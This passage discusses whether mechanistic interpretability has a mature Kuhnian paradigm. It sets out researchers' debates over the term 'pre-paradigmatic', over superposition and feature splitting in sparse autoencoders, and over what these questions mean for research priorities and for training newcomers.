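Kuhn expected members of a mature community to have absorbed the same literature. By that standard, mechanistic interpretability in 2023 looked more like one school among several than a whole field.

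### Arguments over a word

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher, accepted for the sake of argument that "pre-paradigmatic" might be the wrong word, but asked Sharkey for another term for fields with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that really matter. Daniel Tan answered that one could just say the field "lacks good paradigms". Benson-Tilsen insisted on an adjective, because it would help people group fields that have something in common and ask how to do research in them. Tan didn't see what the word would add.

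Tan had made his own case in 2024 by asking whether there is good reason to believe each candidate, whether it applies widely, and whether others can build on it. He rated Elhage's mathematical account of transformers very highly but thought it worked at too low a level, much as a complete account of an organism's chemistry wouldn't reveal whether the organism has goals. He was more critical of the idea that models represent concepts as directions, because when a search for a direction fails, researchers can't easily tell whether the concept isn't stored that way or the dataset is poor. He thought superposition was probably right but that researchers had not yet ruled out its rivals.

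Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic in *Evaluating Explanations*. They think the field has "begun to congeal", since it has survey papers, a workshop at a major conference, and widely shared problems and methods. They accept that a field can have normal science without general laws, but believe fields with laws to test have tended to progress faster. They worry that counting and labelling a model's features could become like naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact.

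Much of this disagreement is about words. Sharkey, Tan and Benson-Tilsen all think the present paradigm is inadequate, and Sharkey told Shai he wasn't sure the label mattered much for what anyone should do. In Kuhn's later terms, Benson-Tilsen is asking whether interpretability has the mature kind of paradigm, and whether its puzzles are the right ones.

Several of the disagreements behind these classifications would change what people work on. If feature splitting is a flaw in particular SAE designs, researchers should keep improving them, for instance with the nested dictionaries that reduce absorption. But if it comes from treating features as basic, they should analyze the weights instead. Testing both methods on the same practical tasks in the same larger model, with fine-tuning and prompting as baselines, could help decide this. Bushnaq's team has compared its weight-based method with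 transcoders, but only in a small model. The method's clear lead in reconstruction at a given sparsity disappeared when the team matched the training objectives.

Benson-Tilsen's point bears on how to train newcomers. If the existing puzzles lead towards the questions that matter, a student who finds induction heads in a week has made a good start. If they don't, the same exercise teaches the student to look for the wrong kind of problem, and funders should pay more people to work on foundations, even though most of them will have little to show for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that some of those foundations will come from researchers already looking for general principles of deep learning.
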